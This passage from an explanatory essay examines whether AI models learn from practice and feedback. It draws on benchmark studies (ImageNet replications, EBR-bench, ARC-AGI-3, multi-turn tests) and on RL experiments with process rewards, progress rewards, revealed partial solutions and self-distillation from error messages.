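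### New items collected in the same way

Most of these tests change an item's familiarity and its difficulty at the same time. An example from image recognition separates the two better. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare systems. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, but accuracy on the new photographs was 11 to 14 percentage points lower.

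The ranking of the systems barely changed between the two tests, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. If years of tuning to the old test had caused the drop in scores, the newest and most heavily tuned systems should have gained little on the new test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder.

They also measured difficulty without relying on the systems' mistakes. Workers had judged whether each photograph showed the object in its label, and clearer pictures received more agreement. When the researchers used only the candidates with the highest agreement, accuracy was slightly higher than on the original test. The main version of the new test matched the original's average agreement. But with only a few workers per photograph, an unclear picture can receive high agreement by luck, so a set that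 seems to match may be harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) corrected for this error and found that only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same regularity in many other tests, including satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. Across a wide range of systems, accuracy on new data was closely predictable from accuracy on old data. The relation is roughly a straight line after a transformation:

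Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, if a = 1 and b = −0.4, a system that scored 75% on the old test would score about 61% on the new one, and a system that scored 85% would score about 74%. Both do worse on the new data, but the better system's lead grows from 10 points to 13. This is roughly what the difficulty account predicts.

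Miller and colleagues found exceptions to this pattern, with much weaker correlations for some artificially corrupted images and for tissue samples from different hospitals. Researchers at Stanford have since connected such failures to spurious correlations, cues that predict the answer in one dataset but not in another. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) compared accuracy on common and uncommon groups within a dataset and found a curve instead of a line. The curve bent more when they strengthened the spurious correlations in the training data.

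A shift in the data exposes a shortcut only if it makes the shortcut less reliable than the proper method. Suppose most photographs of cows show grass. One classifier looks only at the background and is right 90% of the time, while another looks at the animal's shape and is right 80% of the time. If the background is still a correct guide in 85% of new photographs, the first classifier remains ahead. If that figure drops to 10%, the first classifier does far worse than the second.

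*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which new data can reliably detect a model's dependence on such cues. Under those conditions, models' accuracy on old data should not correlate strongly with their accuracy on new data, but on most popular benchmarks for this purpose, it does. A strong correlation may therefore mean that the cues were still useful in the new data, and it can't establish that the models don't depend on them.

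Difficulty is a good explanation for most of the ImageNet drop, because people also found the new photographs less clear, but not for the car-wash failure, because people find such questions easy. The car-wash question also makes the usual cue misleading, since a short distance no longer means that walking is sensible. A benchmark of ordinary journeys could not distinguish a model that takes the purpose of a trip into account from one that uses only its length.

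## Tests that let the model try, see the result and try again

Someone who walked to the car wash would see on arrival that the car was still at home. A model that recommends walking gets no such feedback, because the test ends with its answer. Other tests let a model act, see the result and try again. They are most relevant to the feedback account, which implies that models will often keep failing even when they can see the results of their actions.

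A model's scores can stay flat over repeated attempts for any of three reasons. The model may not explore enough to get a result it could learn from. It may get such a result but not learn from it. Or it may learn something but not retain it until the next attempt.

### Thirty rounds of a board game

In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a game in which the player explores a wilderness, deals with obstacles and pursues objectives, almost entirely by playing cards. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, chose the game for its benchmark, EBR-bench, because it is relatively obscure and needs little spatial reasoning. Models are therefore unlikely to have memorised good play, and weak vision shouldn't hold them back much. One playthrough covers the first five days of a longer campaign, has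 21 objectives and takes a person two to four hours.

Models received the rulebook, a card database and a map. They played 10 or 30 times, depending on the setting. Epoch told them to maximise their score in the last fifth of the playthroughs, and they could experiment in all the earlier ones. Epoch also encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes.

Over 30 playthroughs, the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat. All three remained far below 20, the score of the one experienced player used as the human comparison at launch. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did better than their predecessors GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started higher. Epoch warned that its estimates were noisy and that the older GPT-5.2 might be about as good as GPT-5.5.

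The main tactical problem was what the game calls fatigue. Each point of fatigue removes a card from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Epoch's figures fit a simple formula for a 24-card deck:

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + f)

Here f is the average fatigue per round, and the 1 is presumably the card a player draws each round. An expert keeps f at about 0.6 and gets 15 rounds a day. Random play results in an f of 3.5 and about 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both averaged 2.1, which gave them about 7.7 rounds to reach objectives, roughly half as many as the expert. The models often went for an objective without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that were draining their decks.

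The models also explored little. Players build a deck before each playthrough, and Epoch estimates that the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. The main choices alone give 32 types of deck, but every model used its most common type in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and some used nothing else. Opus 4.8 tried only a quarter to a fifth as many decks as GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended playthroughs 21 to 24 of its 30 as quickly as possible to get to the ones that counted.

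Besides exploring poorly, models had trouble turning general advice into good moves. In another setting, Epoch gave them a strategy guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. This removed most of the need to explore or work out lessons, but models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives than in the basic ten-playthrough setting. A later guide, which recommended a specific deck and listed the steps to follow, helped more, so some of the earlier shortfall came from poor execution rather than a failure to learn.

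Epoch interpreted the July results as evidence that models remain fairly limited by their training distributions. It thought focused training on such games could plausibly raise scores and that companies probably hadn't made this a priority. The flat scores are consistent with this coverage account but don't establish it. They show that practice during use didn't help these models, whatever the reason for their weak start. Epoch also cautioned that another setup might produce better play, though a few informal trials with code execution and with the commercial harnesses Claude Code and Codex had found no significant difference.

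### Practice begins to help

The July finding was out of date by October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. Epoch had by then introduced a better measure of learning. Each model does one run of ten playthroughs, of which only the last two count, and a separate run of just two playthroughs, in which it must score as high as possible immediately. Then

learning score = best of the last two after eight practice games − best of two without practice

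The learning score subtracts what the model could already do at the start. If a company had trained its model on similar games, both terms should rise, so the learning score is harder to inflate than the raw score. But a model that starts near 21 has little left to gain, which limits its learning score.

In July, learning scores were either indistinguishable from zero or negative. A negative score means that a model played worse after eight practice games than with none. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives, almost a quarter of the total, from practice in one experimental setting, and other frontier models had gained two or three. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from one setting and Epoch had reduced its larger experiments from ten runs to five. Still, the result shows that current models can learn at least a little from practice.

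Epoch also recruited 15 people for a human comparison, and 13 completed it. They could play up to ten times, using a text interface built on the same game engine, and earned $30 an hour plus a bonus for high scores. The best person reached all 21 objectives. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Epoch reported that frontier models scored above the median person on average and occasionally matched the best. The recruits came from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators and had varied experience with games, so they don't represent people in general.

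A high score does not show that a model improved with practice. In *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*, Simon Chen (2026) reports that frontier models now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting of another card game and up to 20% at the hardest. Months earlier, frontier models could barely win. These gains are from one generation of models to the next, and they could come from better training on games without any improvement in how a model learns while it plays.

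Astra reached a perfect score at Earthborne Rangers in over half its attempts by exploiting a single card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, the staff page of one of the benchmark's researchers. The card let players avoid much of the work of managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Epoch has since banned the card, although it considers the approach legitimate and the best human player also used it. Earlier models had explored enough to find and play the card, but they hadn't learned how much it could do. Astra may have learned this by playing or by reading the card carefully, and only the first would count as learning from feedback.

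### Notes and summaries as memory

EBR-bench comes close to testing a commenter's reply to Patel that models might learn on the job by keeping notes in files. The models' internal settings don't change between playthroughs, and the full record of a game is too long to keep. When the text in use reaches a set length, the software replaces it with a summary. This step, called compaction, happens several times in each playthrough. A model can keep what it learns only in those summaries or in its notes.

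The timing of compaction can matter as much as practice does. Epoch compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction at about 90% of the longest text each model could handle. With the earlier compaction, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher (about 2.8 objectives), while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower (about 2.5 objectives). More memory evidently doesn't always help, perhaps because old material distracts some models.

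Generality Labs, which Epoch hired to audit the benchmark in July, found that the agents' notes often filled up with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy, and that the agents failed to correct contradictions. More room for notes wouldn't have helped, because the problem was what the agents chose to write. The auditors suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch declined, because it regards a model's ability to organise its own notes as part of what the test should measure. The auditors concluded that the benchmark "may measure continual learning" but is weaker because it doesn't bring out the models' full ability. Epoch accepts that the models could probably score higher.

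Epoch also ran versions with 18 playthroughs, but dropped them because of their cost and because the longer practice consistently produced null results. The agents tended to repeat the same strategies, so Epoch began testing a setup in which one agent can assign games to as many as four others.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests learning over a much shorter period. Its small turn-based games come without instructions, so players have to experiment to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve every game. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with a human baseline, so a model loses points for unnecessary actions even if it finishes the level.

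When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, according to figures ARC Prize revised in April. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward the notes a model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness.

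| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning mostly helped, although Astra did better with none than with a little. With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning made little difference, and Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort than it did with maximum effort on the Standard harness. Good records apparently helped more than thinking afresh at every move. On the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

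Comparing models over time requires testing them on the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times as high as Sol.

### What the gap between harnesses means

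OpenAI had already tested the effect of memory on Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

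Most of the 25 points Sol gained must come from being able to keep its conclusions. Sol had the same training in both conditions, so missing examples can't explain the gain. A general inability to learn from results can't explain it either, because Sol did learn once it could keep its conclusions. OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize found a similar gap when it ran Astra itself.

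Some of the lost points may also come from unfamiliarity. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that removes that reasoning both takes away information and puts the model in a situation its training didn't cover. To separate the two effects, a developer could train one copy of a model to work from short notes alone and see how much of the gap remained.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it provides all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should manage under those conditions. This demand is reasonable if the aim is to measure what a model can do by itself. But people who use Astra at work will usually have OpenAI's memory features switched on, so for them the higher score better indicates how Astra will perform on such games.

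Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with the harness the company develops, against an official score of 30.16%. This would extend the pattern to another company's model, but Strands Agents is reporting on its own product, and the two scores may come from different sets of games.

### What the rise means

Astra also learned from little experience. Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to continue to need fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games. It now observes that frontier models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand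 how a game works.

Astra's notes suggest how it did this. It invented a shorthand for object positions, the rules it had inferred and its unfinished plans. In a separate setup with a code interpreter, it wrote small programs for individual games. For a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote one program to find a route, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to explore and learn by checking its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize's human testers had no code interpreter, so results from that setup can't be fairly compared with theirs.

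These results count strongly against the practice version of the feedback account as a description of Astra, at least in games of this kind. They don't show what caused the improvement. The reported scores come from games kept separate from the public demonstration games, so memorised solutions are unlikely. But Astra's training may have included many other puzzle games, in which case better coverage would explain part of the rise from 0.50%. Such training would also be practice at exploring unfamiliar games, which is the remedy that follows from the feedback account, so it is hard for outsiders to tell the two explanations apart.

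The puzzle games are also unusually easy to learn from. Each action has an immediate result, and that result is always the same in the same situation. In the board game Earthborne Rangers, a player chooses a deck hours before finding out how well it did, and many decisions in between also affect the score. The models also have to discover the 21 objectives themselves. These difficulties may be why practice still yields modest gains there. Most jobs are more like the board game than the puzzle games in these respects.

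### Instructions revealed one at a time

Models also have to react to new instructions, because users often leave out part of what they want and supply it later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into pieces. A simulated user might ask for a program in the first message, give the input format in the second and mention an exception in the third. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising, performance was 39% lower on average than when the models received the full instruction at once.

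Splitting an instruction also changes its wording, which might lose some detail. To check this, Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into one message as a list. Models then did about 95% as well as with the original instruction. The rewording therefore explains little of the drop. The models could do the tasks but failed because the information arrived in stages.

Laban and colleagues ran models repeatedly on the same instructions. They defined a model's aptitude as its 90th-percentile score and its unreliability as the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. A model with a 90th-percentile score of 90 and a 10th-percentile score of 40 has an aptitude of 90 and an unreliability of 50. When instructions were split across several messages, aptitude fell by about 16% and unreliability more than doubled, so scores dropped much more in bad runs than in good ones. Models tended to guess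 the missing details early, propose a full solution, and keep it even when later messages contradicted the guess.

This was mainly a failure to draw the lesson from new information, because each missing detail eventually arrived and the models still didn't revise their answers enough. Poor exploration can explain some of it, since a model could have asked a question before answering. Forgetting doesn't explain it, because the whole conversation stayed in context. The figures describe models from 2025, before much of the recent improvement at long tasks. However, the contradictory notes that auditors found in EBR-bench a year later suggest that newer agents could still have trouble giving up an early conclusion.

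### A model's own errors in view

Seeing earlier attempts can even hurt a model's performance. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a task that required almost no planning or knowledge. Each model had a list that paired words with numbers. At every turn, it received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Models that were almost perfect at first became less accurate as the turns went on.

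The models made more mistakes when the history contained more of their earlier errors, apart from any effect of the text's length. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history, keeping its length the same but changing how many of the model's earlier answers were wrong, and then measured accuracy at the same late turn. Any decline that remained with an error-free history had to come from length. The researchers checked only whether the model had updated the previous total correctly, so an inherited wrong total didn't count against it.

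A model that learned to predict text may follow mistakes with another mistake, because a document full of mistakes would probably continue that way. In imitation-learning theory, errors compound for a different reason, because a mistake takes the learner into situations it has never practised. Here every turn asks for the same lookup and addition, but an error is still more likely after earlier errors, so the chance of an error is not constant across turns.

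Larger models performed more turns correctly but still showed the effect. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it, probably because they recalculated the sum instead of continuing the pattern. If so, the ordinary models had the skill but didn't apply it. Earlier errors may also have contributed to the drop that Golikov and colleagues found when newer reasoning models solved several problems in a row, but the researchers didn't vary the number of errors, so the cause could be length or distraction.

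Nobody told the models in the adding task that their earlier totals were wrong, so the experiment shows that old errors can mislead a model when they aren't flagged. A clear error message gives a model more information, but whether the model uses it depends partly on its training.

### Telling the three failures apart

A final score can't distinguish poor exploration from a missed or forgotten lesson. Testers can tell these failures apart by keeping the model and the task the same and supplying one missing part at a time.

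| What the testers supply | What a large gain suggests | Existing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Records of another player's varied attempts, without advice | The model can draw lessons but didn't explore enough to get them | None here; Epoch AI listed expert playthroughs among the things to try |
| The lessons themselves | The model hadn't found the lessons, through poor exploration or poor inference | Strategy guides raised scores in EBR-bench |
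| The model's own earlier reasoning | The model had drawn useful lessons but lost them | Large gains in ARC-AGI-3 for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
| All the information in one message | The model has the skill but doesn't revise when facts arrive late | Near-complete recovery in the test by Laban and colleagues |

The order matters because each step depends on the one before. Keeping a model's reasoning can't help if the reasoning contains nothing useful, so the large gains in ARC-AGI-3 imply that Sol and Astra were already exploring and drawing lessons well enough to benefit. A strategy guide makes up for both poor exploration and poor inference, so improvement with it doesn't reveal which was the problem. Other players' records would help to separate the two, since a model that improved with the records had lacked experience, while one that improved only with the guide had trouble working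 out what the experience meant.

Neither game fully tests the retention version of the feedback account. A model carries its notes through one run of Earthborne Rangers or one ARC-AGI-3 game, but Patel is concerned with what a worker remembers over months of varied tasks. A closer test would give an agent a series of different jobs in the same simulated workplace, with a correction in an early job that applies again much later. One copy of the agent would keep its own notes, another would start each job without them, and a third would receive the correction just before needing it. If the third copy did much better than the first, the agent could use the correction but had failed to keep it or find it again.

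## Training experiments that change the reward

If sparse rewards cause failures on long tasks, a model should learn more from the same practice when training also scores its intermediate steps. Researchers can test this by training copies of one model on the same tasks and changing only the reward. In practice, the copies often differ in other ways, because step scores require extra labels or computing power and some methods show the model part of a solution or an error message.

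### How a process reward model works

Most step scores come from a process reward model, which is a language model trained to judge each step of an attempt. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, describe how they built one at OpenAI:

1. A model writes solutions to mathematics problems, with one step per line.
2. People mark the steps as correct, incorrect or unclear, and training uses their marks up to the first incorrect step.
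3. A second model trains to predict these marks from the problem and the solution so far.
4. For a new solution, the second model gives each step a probability of being correct. The product of these probabilities is the score for the whole solution.

A solution with ten steps that each look 98% likely to be correct scores about 82%. If one of those steps looks only 20% likely to be correct, the score falls to about 17%.

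Developers can use such scores to pick the best of many finished solutions or to reward the model during RL. Only RL tests the sparse-reward explanation directly, because picking a solution doesn't change the model that wrote it.

The usual comparison is with an outcome reward model. This is also a trained judge, but its training labels show only whether each solution reached the right answer. It can still score an unfinished solution by estimating whether the attempt will succeed.

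### The comparisons of 2022 and 2023

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran what they call the first comprehensive comparison of these two kinds of feedback on a language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model and school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. People marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels.

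The closest comparison began with a model trained to imitate written solutions. In each round of RL, the model produced 96 candidates per problem and trained on the ones a grader selected. One copy trained on solutions with the right final answer, another on the solutions an outcome reward model scored highest, and a third on the individual steps a process reward model scored highest.

| Grader in RL | Wrong answers, one attempt | Wrong answers, choosing from 96 attempts with a reward model | Right answers with faulty reasoning, same choice |
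|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 41.1% | 14.1% to 14.8% | 3.5% to 4.4% |
| Final answer | 35.0% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Outcome reward model | 31.2% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Process reward model | 34.4% | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The process reward model did no better than the outcome reward model here, and the differences in the last column are within the noise. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the process reward model started as a copy of the outcome reward model and had few labels of its own.

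The kind of training affected the model's reasoning more than its final answers. Another copy of the model was given only five worked examples in its prompt and then trained on final answers alone. When it answered by majority vote, it got 23.5% of problems wrong, close to the 22.3% for the copy trained to imitate written solutions. But its reasoning was faulty in 19.8% of the solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 11.4% for the imitating copy. In one such solution, it reached the right number of face masks after stating that there are two days in a day.

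Surprisingly, the outcome reward model's step scores agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step in arithmetic is easier than working out the final answer. Final answers therefore provided much of the information in step labels, which is consistent with Jia and colleagues' theorem that outcomes can be nearly as informative as step rewards under certain conditions. On less familiar problems, pre-algebra questions from the MATH collection, every model got between 60% and 70% wrong, with no noticeable trend by type of supervision.

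Lightman and colleagues reached a different conclusion about six months later, using models based on GPT-4, problems from MATH and 800,000 step labels. Their best process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat their outcome reward model at every number of candidate solutions, and its lead grew with that number. But the two had trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran smaller experiments in which only the labels differed. To avoid paying for more human labels, they used the large process reward model to label the same solutions in different ways. Step labels worked best for every amount of data.

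Some of the advantage came from more accurate labels rather than more frequent ones. A single verdict from the large model on each solution was a better training label than a check of the final answer, probably because the model detected solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. Step labels still did better than these single verdicts.

The advantage also carried over to new exams. On 234 questions from recent American school exams and mathematics competitions, the process reward model picked a right answer for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. In chemistry, the figures were 80.0%, 68.9% and 71.7%. These results show that a reward model trained on mathematics can help choose answers to other exam questions, but Lightman and colleagues never used its scores in RL, so they don't show that a model trained with those scores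 would solve more of them.

Lightman and colleagues point out that they had a stronger model, harder problems and far more human feedback (about 80 times as many step labels) than the earlier study. Because all three changed at once, the results don't show which mattered most. GSM8K solutions are also short, and a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so knowing which step was wrong adds relatively little. The 2022 process reward model reduced errors only from 14.8% to 14.1% even when choosing among solutions, the task on which Lightman and colleagues found a large advantage.

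### Rewarding progress toward a solution

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reward a reasoning step for how much it raises the chance of eventual success. They don't score steps on correctness alone because a correct step can be useless, such as one that restates the question, and a successful search can include mistaken steps. They report that earlier step scores made from automatic labels had improved on outcome reward models by only 1% to 2%.

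Each step is scored using a helper model μ, called the prover. The score, called the step's advantage A^μ, is the prover's chance of completing the solution correctly after the step minus its chance before the step. The total reward combines this score with the outcome reward, using a weight α.

The prover has to be a different model from the one in training. Averaged over many attempts, RL with an outcome reward already reinforces each step according to the model's own advantage, A^π. Adding α × A^π gives (1 + α) × A^π, which can reduce the noise in training but pushes the model in the same direction.

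The prover also can't be too weak or too strong. Suppose a step raises the model's chance of success from 2% to 5%. A prover that makes four attempts and keeps the best one would succeed about 8% of the time before the step and 19% after it, so the difference grows from 3 percentage points to 11. With 200 attempts, it would succeed about 98% of the time before the step and almost always after it, so the difference shrinks to 2 points.

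To build the scorer, the researchers had a prover write solutions and complete them repeatedly from many intermediate points, then trained the scorer to predict how often the completions from each point succeeded. They then trained the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 on MATH. Accuracy on test problems was more than 7% higher than with RL that used only an outcome reward model, and training reached the same accuracy with about a sixth as many samples. Building the scorer also requires many sampled completions, so the reduction in total computing power may be smaller.

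These results support the sparse-reward explanation much better than a test of choosing solutions does, because the training reward changed while the model and tasks stayed the same. However, Setlur and colleagues used a separate prover, which added information about what another model could complete. They report accuracy on mathematics problems, so it is unclear whether the gains carry over to other kinds of work.

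### When the model never succeeds

Step scores estimated from completed attempts stay at zero until at least one attempt succeeds, as in the ten-stage task. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on a search task. The model receives a list of connections in a network with ten branches of ten points each, and has to find the path from the centre to a given endpoint. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, never found the path at the start of training.

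The researchers tried ordinary RL with outcome rewards and three methods meant to improve on it. One scored steps by the model's own chance of completing the task, one used the progress rewards described above, and one encouraged varied attempts. The success rate stayed at zero with all four methods. Each run used four H100 processors for up to 24 hours or 1,000 rounds, but the researchers trained the two step-scoring methods for about five times as long because their rounds were slower. All four methods worked on a much smaller network, which the model initially solved about 20% of the time.

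The researchers also used provers that could already solve 65% and 85% of the large networks. These gave non-zero scores for about half or more of the steps, but the model still failed and often just repeated characters. More frequent rewards evidently aren't enough unless they guide the model towards something it can do. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers worked too differently from the model in training.

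Once the training tasks included networks with five branches of five points, the model learned to solve the large networks as well, using the same RL method and only a final score as the reward. A model trained on the five-by-five networks alone solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten ones. This is substantial transfer to larger cases of the same task, but the experiment did not test other tasks.

A further comparison suggests that the sparse-reward account, in which easier tasks help by making rewards more frequent, doesn't fully explain this result. Networks with two branches of five points, or five branches of two, also gave the model frequent rewards, and it learned to solve nearly all of them, but it made no progress on the large networks. With two branches, it learned to explore only two before answering, and with short branches, it learned to look up the answer without searching. To help,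 the easier tasks had to be solvable and also require the same skill as the hard ones, as the coverage account predicts.

Finding the right difficulty may be hard for tasks less tidy than a network. Mixing all the sizes also worked, so a developer may be able to include a wide range of easier tasks without knowing which will help. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, where RL extended a model's ability when the model practised problems just beyond its reach.

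### Starting partway through a solution

Another way to help a model succeed sometimes is to give it the beginning of a correct solution and reward it for completing the rest. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) explains why this can make a long task manageable. A developer can reveal everything but the last step, train the model on that step, and then reveal less and less. The model then faces a series of short searches instead of one long one. In the ten-stage task, each search would take about two attempts per success, compared with 1,024 for the whole task at once, if the model keeps what it learned about the later stages.

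In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) call their version PrefixRL. They chose 1,000 mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had failed in all 512 attempts, and kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each. For every problem, they created three easier versions that revealed between 40% and 80% of the solution, and trained the model on these and the originals.

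In the strongest baseline, the model was trained to imitate the same correct solutions before ordinary RL. PrefixRL reached the same training accuracy with half as much compute, even counting the compute used to find the solutions. With equal compute, its final accuracy on the original problems was about 45 percentage points higher than the baseline's. For a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the lead was about 30 points.

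The revealed solutions could help PrefixRL outperform ordinary RL in two ways, by making success more frequent and by adding examples of good reasoning. The imitation baseline helps to separate these explanations because it trained on the same solutions. Most of PrefixRL's advantage over that baseline must therefore come from how PrefixRL used the solutions. They came from the model's own attempts, so they contained no methods from a more capable model, but they exposed the model during training to correct reasoning that it almost never produced.

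The model also learned to do more than copy the text it was shown. In one problem, that text often referred to a theorem by Erdős and Gallai, but the model gradually switched to another theorem, including when it started the problem from scratch. In another experiment, training only on partly solved problems improved performance on the full problems.

The gains carried over to competition problems outside the training set. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, PrefixRL's accuracy on one attempt was 12% higher than that of the strongest imitation baseline. These are still mathematics problems with short, checkable answers, and an experiment with only three problems suggests that gains carry over less well between unrelated problems even within mathematics. The model trained on one hard problem while being shown another problem and its solution. When the same strategy solved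 both problems, the model improved greatly on both. With four attempts per problem, it succeeded 63% and 60% of the time, whereas ordinary RL on the first problem alone reached 18% on that problem. When the two problems were unrelated, showing the second gave no such benefit.

*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts the length of the revealed part during training to keep the success rate near a chosen target, then reduces that length to zero. It tests this method on hard mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, measuring accuracy without any revealed text against total training computation. The experiment therefore tests efficiency on the same general kind of task, not transfer to different work.

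Training can also start the model from a bad partial solution. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) uses problems that the model already solves almost every time. The model learns little from them under ordinary RL, because nearly every attempt gets the same score. When it has to continue from the opening of a failed attempt, the outcome is uncertain again and it practises recovering from mistakes. This made the model better at recovering from misleading partial solutions than standard RL did. Performance eventually levelled off, but collecting new failures from the improved model brought further gains.

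The grader still gives only a final score, so this gain doesn't depend on rewarding individual steps. The gain fits the practice version of the feedback account, which predicts that models need experience of situations their own mistakes create. But the new starting points also make a mixture of successes and failures more likely, which gives RL more to learn from. A fair test of the feedback account would use starting points that contain no mistakes but lead to the same success rate.

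### Turning error messages into a training signal

When a program fails a test, the computer often reports more than the failure. It may name the line that divided by zero and the input that caused it. Ordinary RL reduces all of this to a score of 0. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the whole message:

1. The model attempts a problem without seeing any feedback.
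2. The test environment returns a message, such as an error report. If another attempt succeeded, the method can supply that solution too.
3. The same model reads the problem and the feedback, then recalculates how likely it considers each word piece in the original attempt.
4. Training moves the model's ordinary predictions closer to the ones it made with feedback.

For a possible next word piece w at position t, the training signal is

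A_t(w) = log [probability of w with feedback / probability of w without feedback]

Suppose a model asked for the numbers up to n writes code that includes n, and the feedback is not to include it. If the feedback lowers the probability of the faulty word piece from 80% to 10%, that word piece gets a signal of log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1. Word pieces that the feedback doesn't affect get a signal near zero. This takes little extra computation because the model rereads its attempt instead of writing another.

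The baseline was an improved form of GRPO, a common RL method that compares each attempt's score with the average for a group. On 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B improved from 27.9% to 48.8% with self-distillation and to 41.2% with GRPO. Self-distillation matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. The model trained on these same problems with half of the tests and was scored on the full set, so the gain is not evidence that it could solve new problems.

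Error messages give the model information about its actions, but they also let training score individual word pieces. In one of the few experiments to separate these effects, Hübotter and colleagues averaged the scores for each attempt into a single number. This kept the written feedback but made credit assignment no more detailed than in GRPO. Training still beat GRPO, so the content of the feedback helped on its own. Restoring the separate scores with the same feedback improved accuracy further, so more detailed credit assignment helped too.

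The type of feedback also affected accuracy, which after 60 rounds was 39.9% with only error messages, 42.6% with only the model's own successful solutions, and 48.3% with both. In other experiments on science questions and tool use, the method had no error messages and could compare failed attempts only with successful ones. After up to five hours of training on four GH200 processors, its average accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. GRPO did better in some cases, including biology with both models.

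Neither method brought a clear gain on different kinds of task:

| Test | Before training | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems used in training | 27.9% | 41.2% | 48.8% |
| Following exact format instructions | 83.9% | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| Difficult user requests | 14.0% | 12.0% | 12.3% |
| Creative writing | 13.7% | 10.8% | 11.1% |
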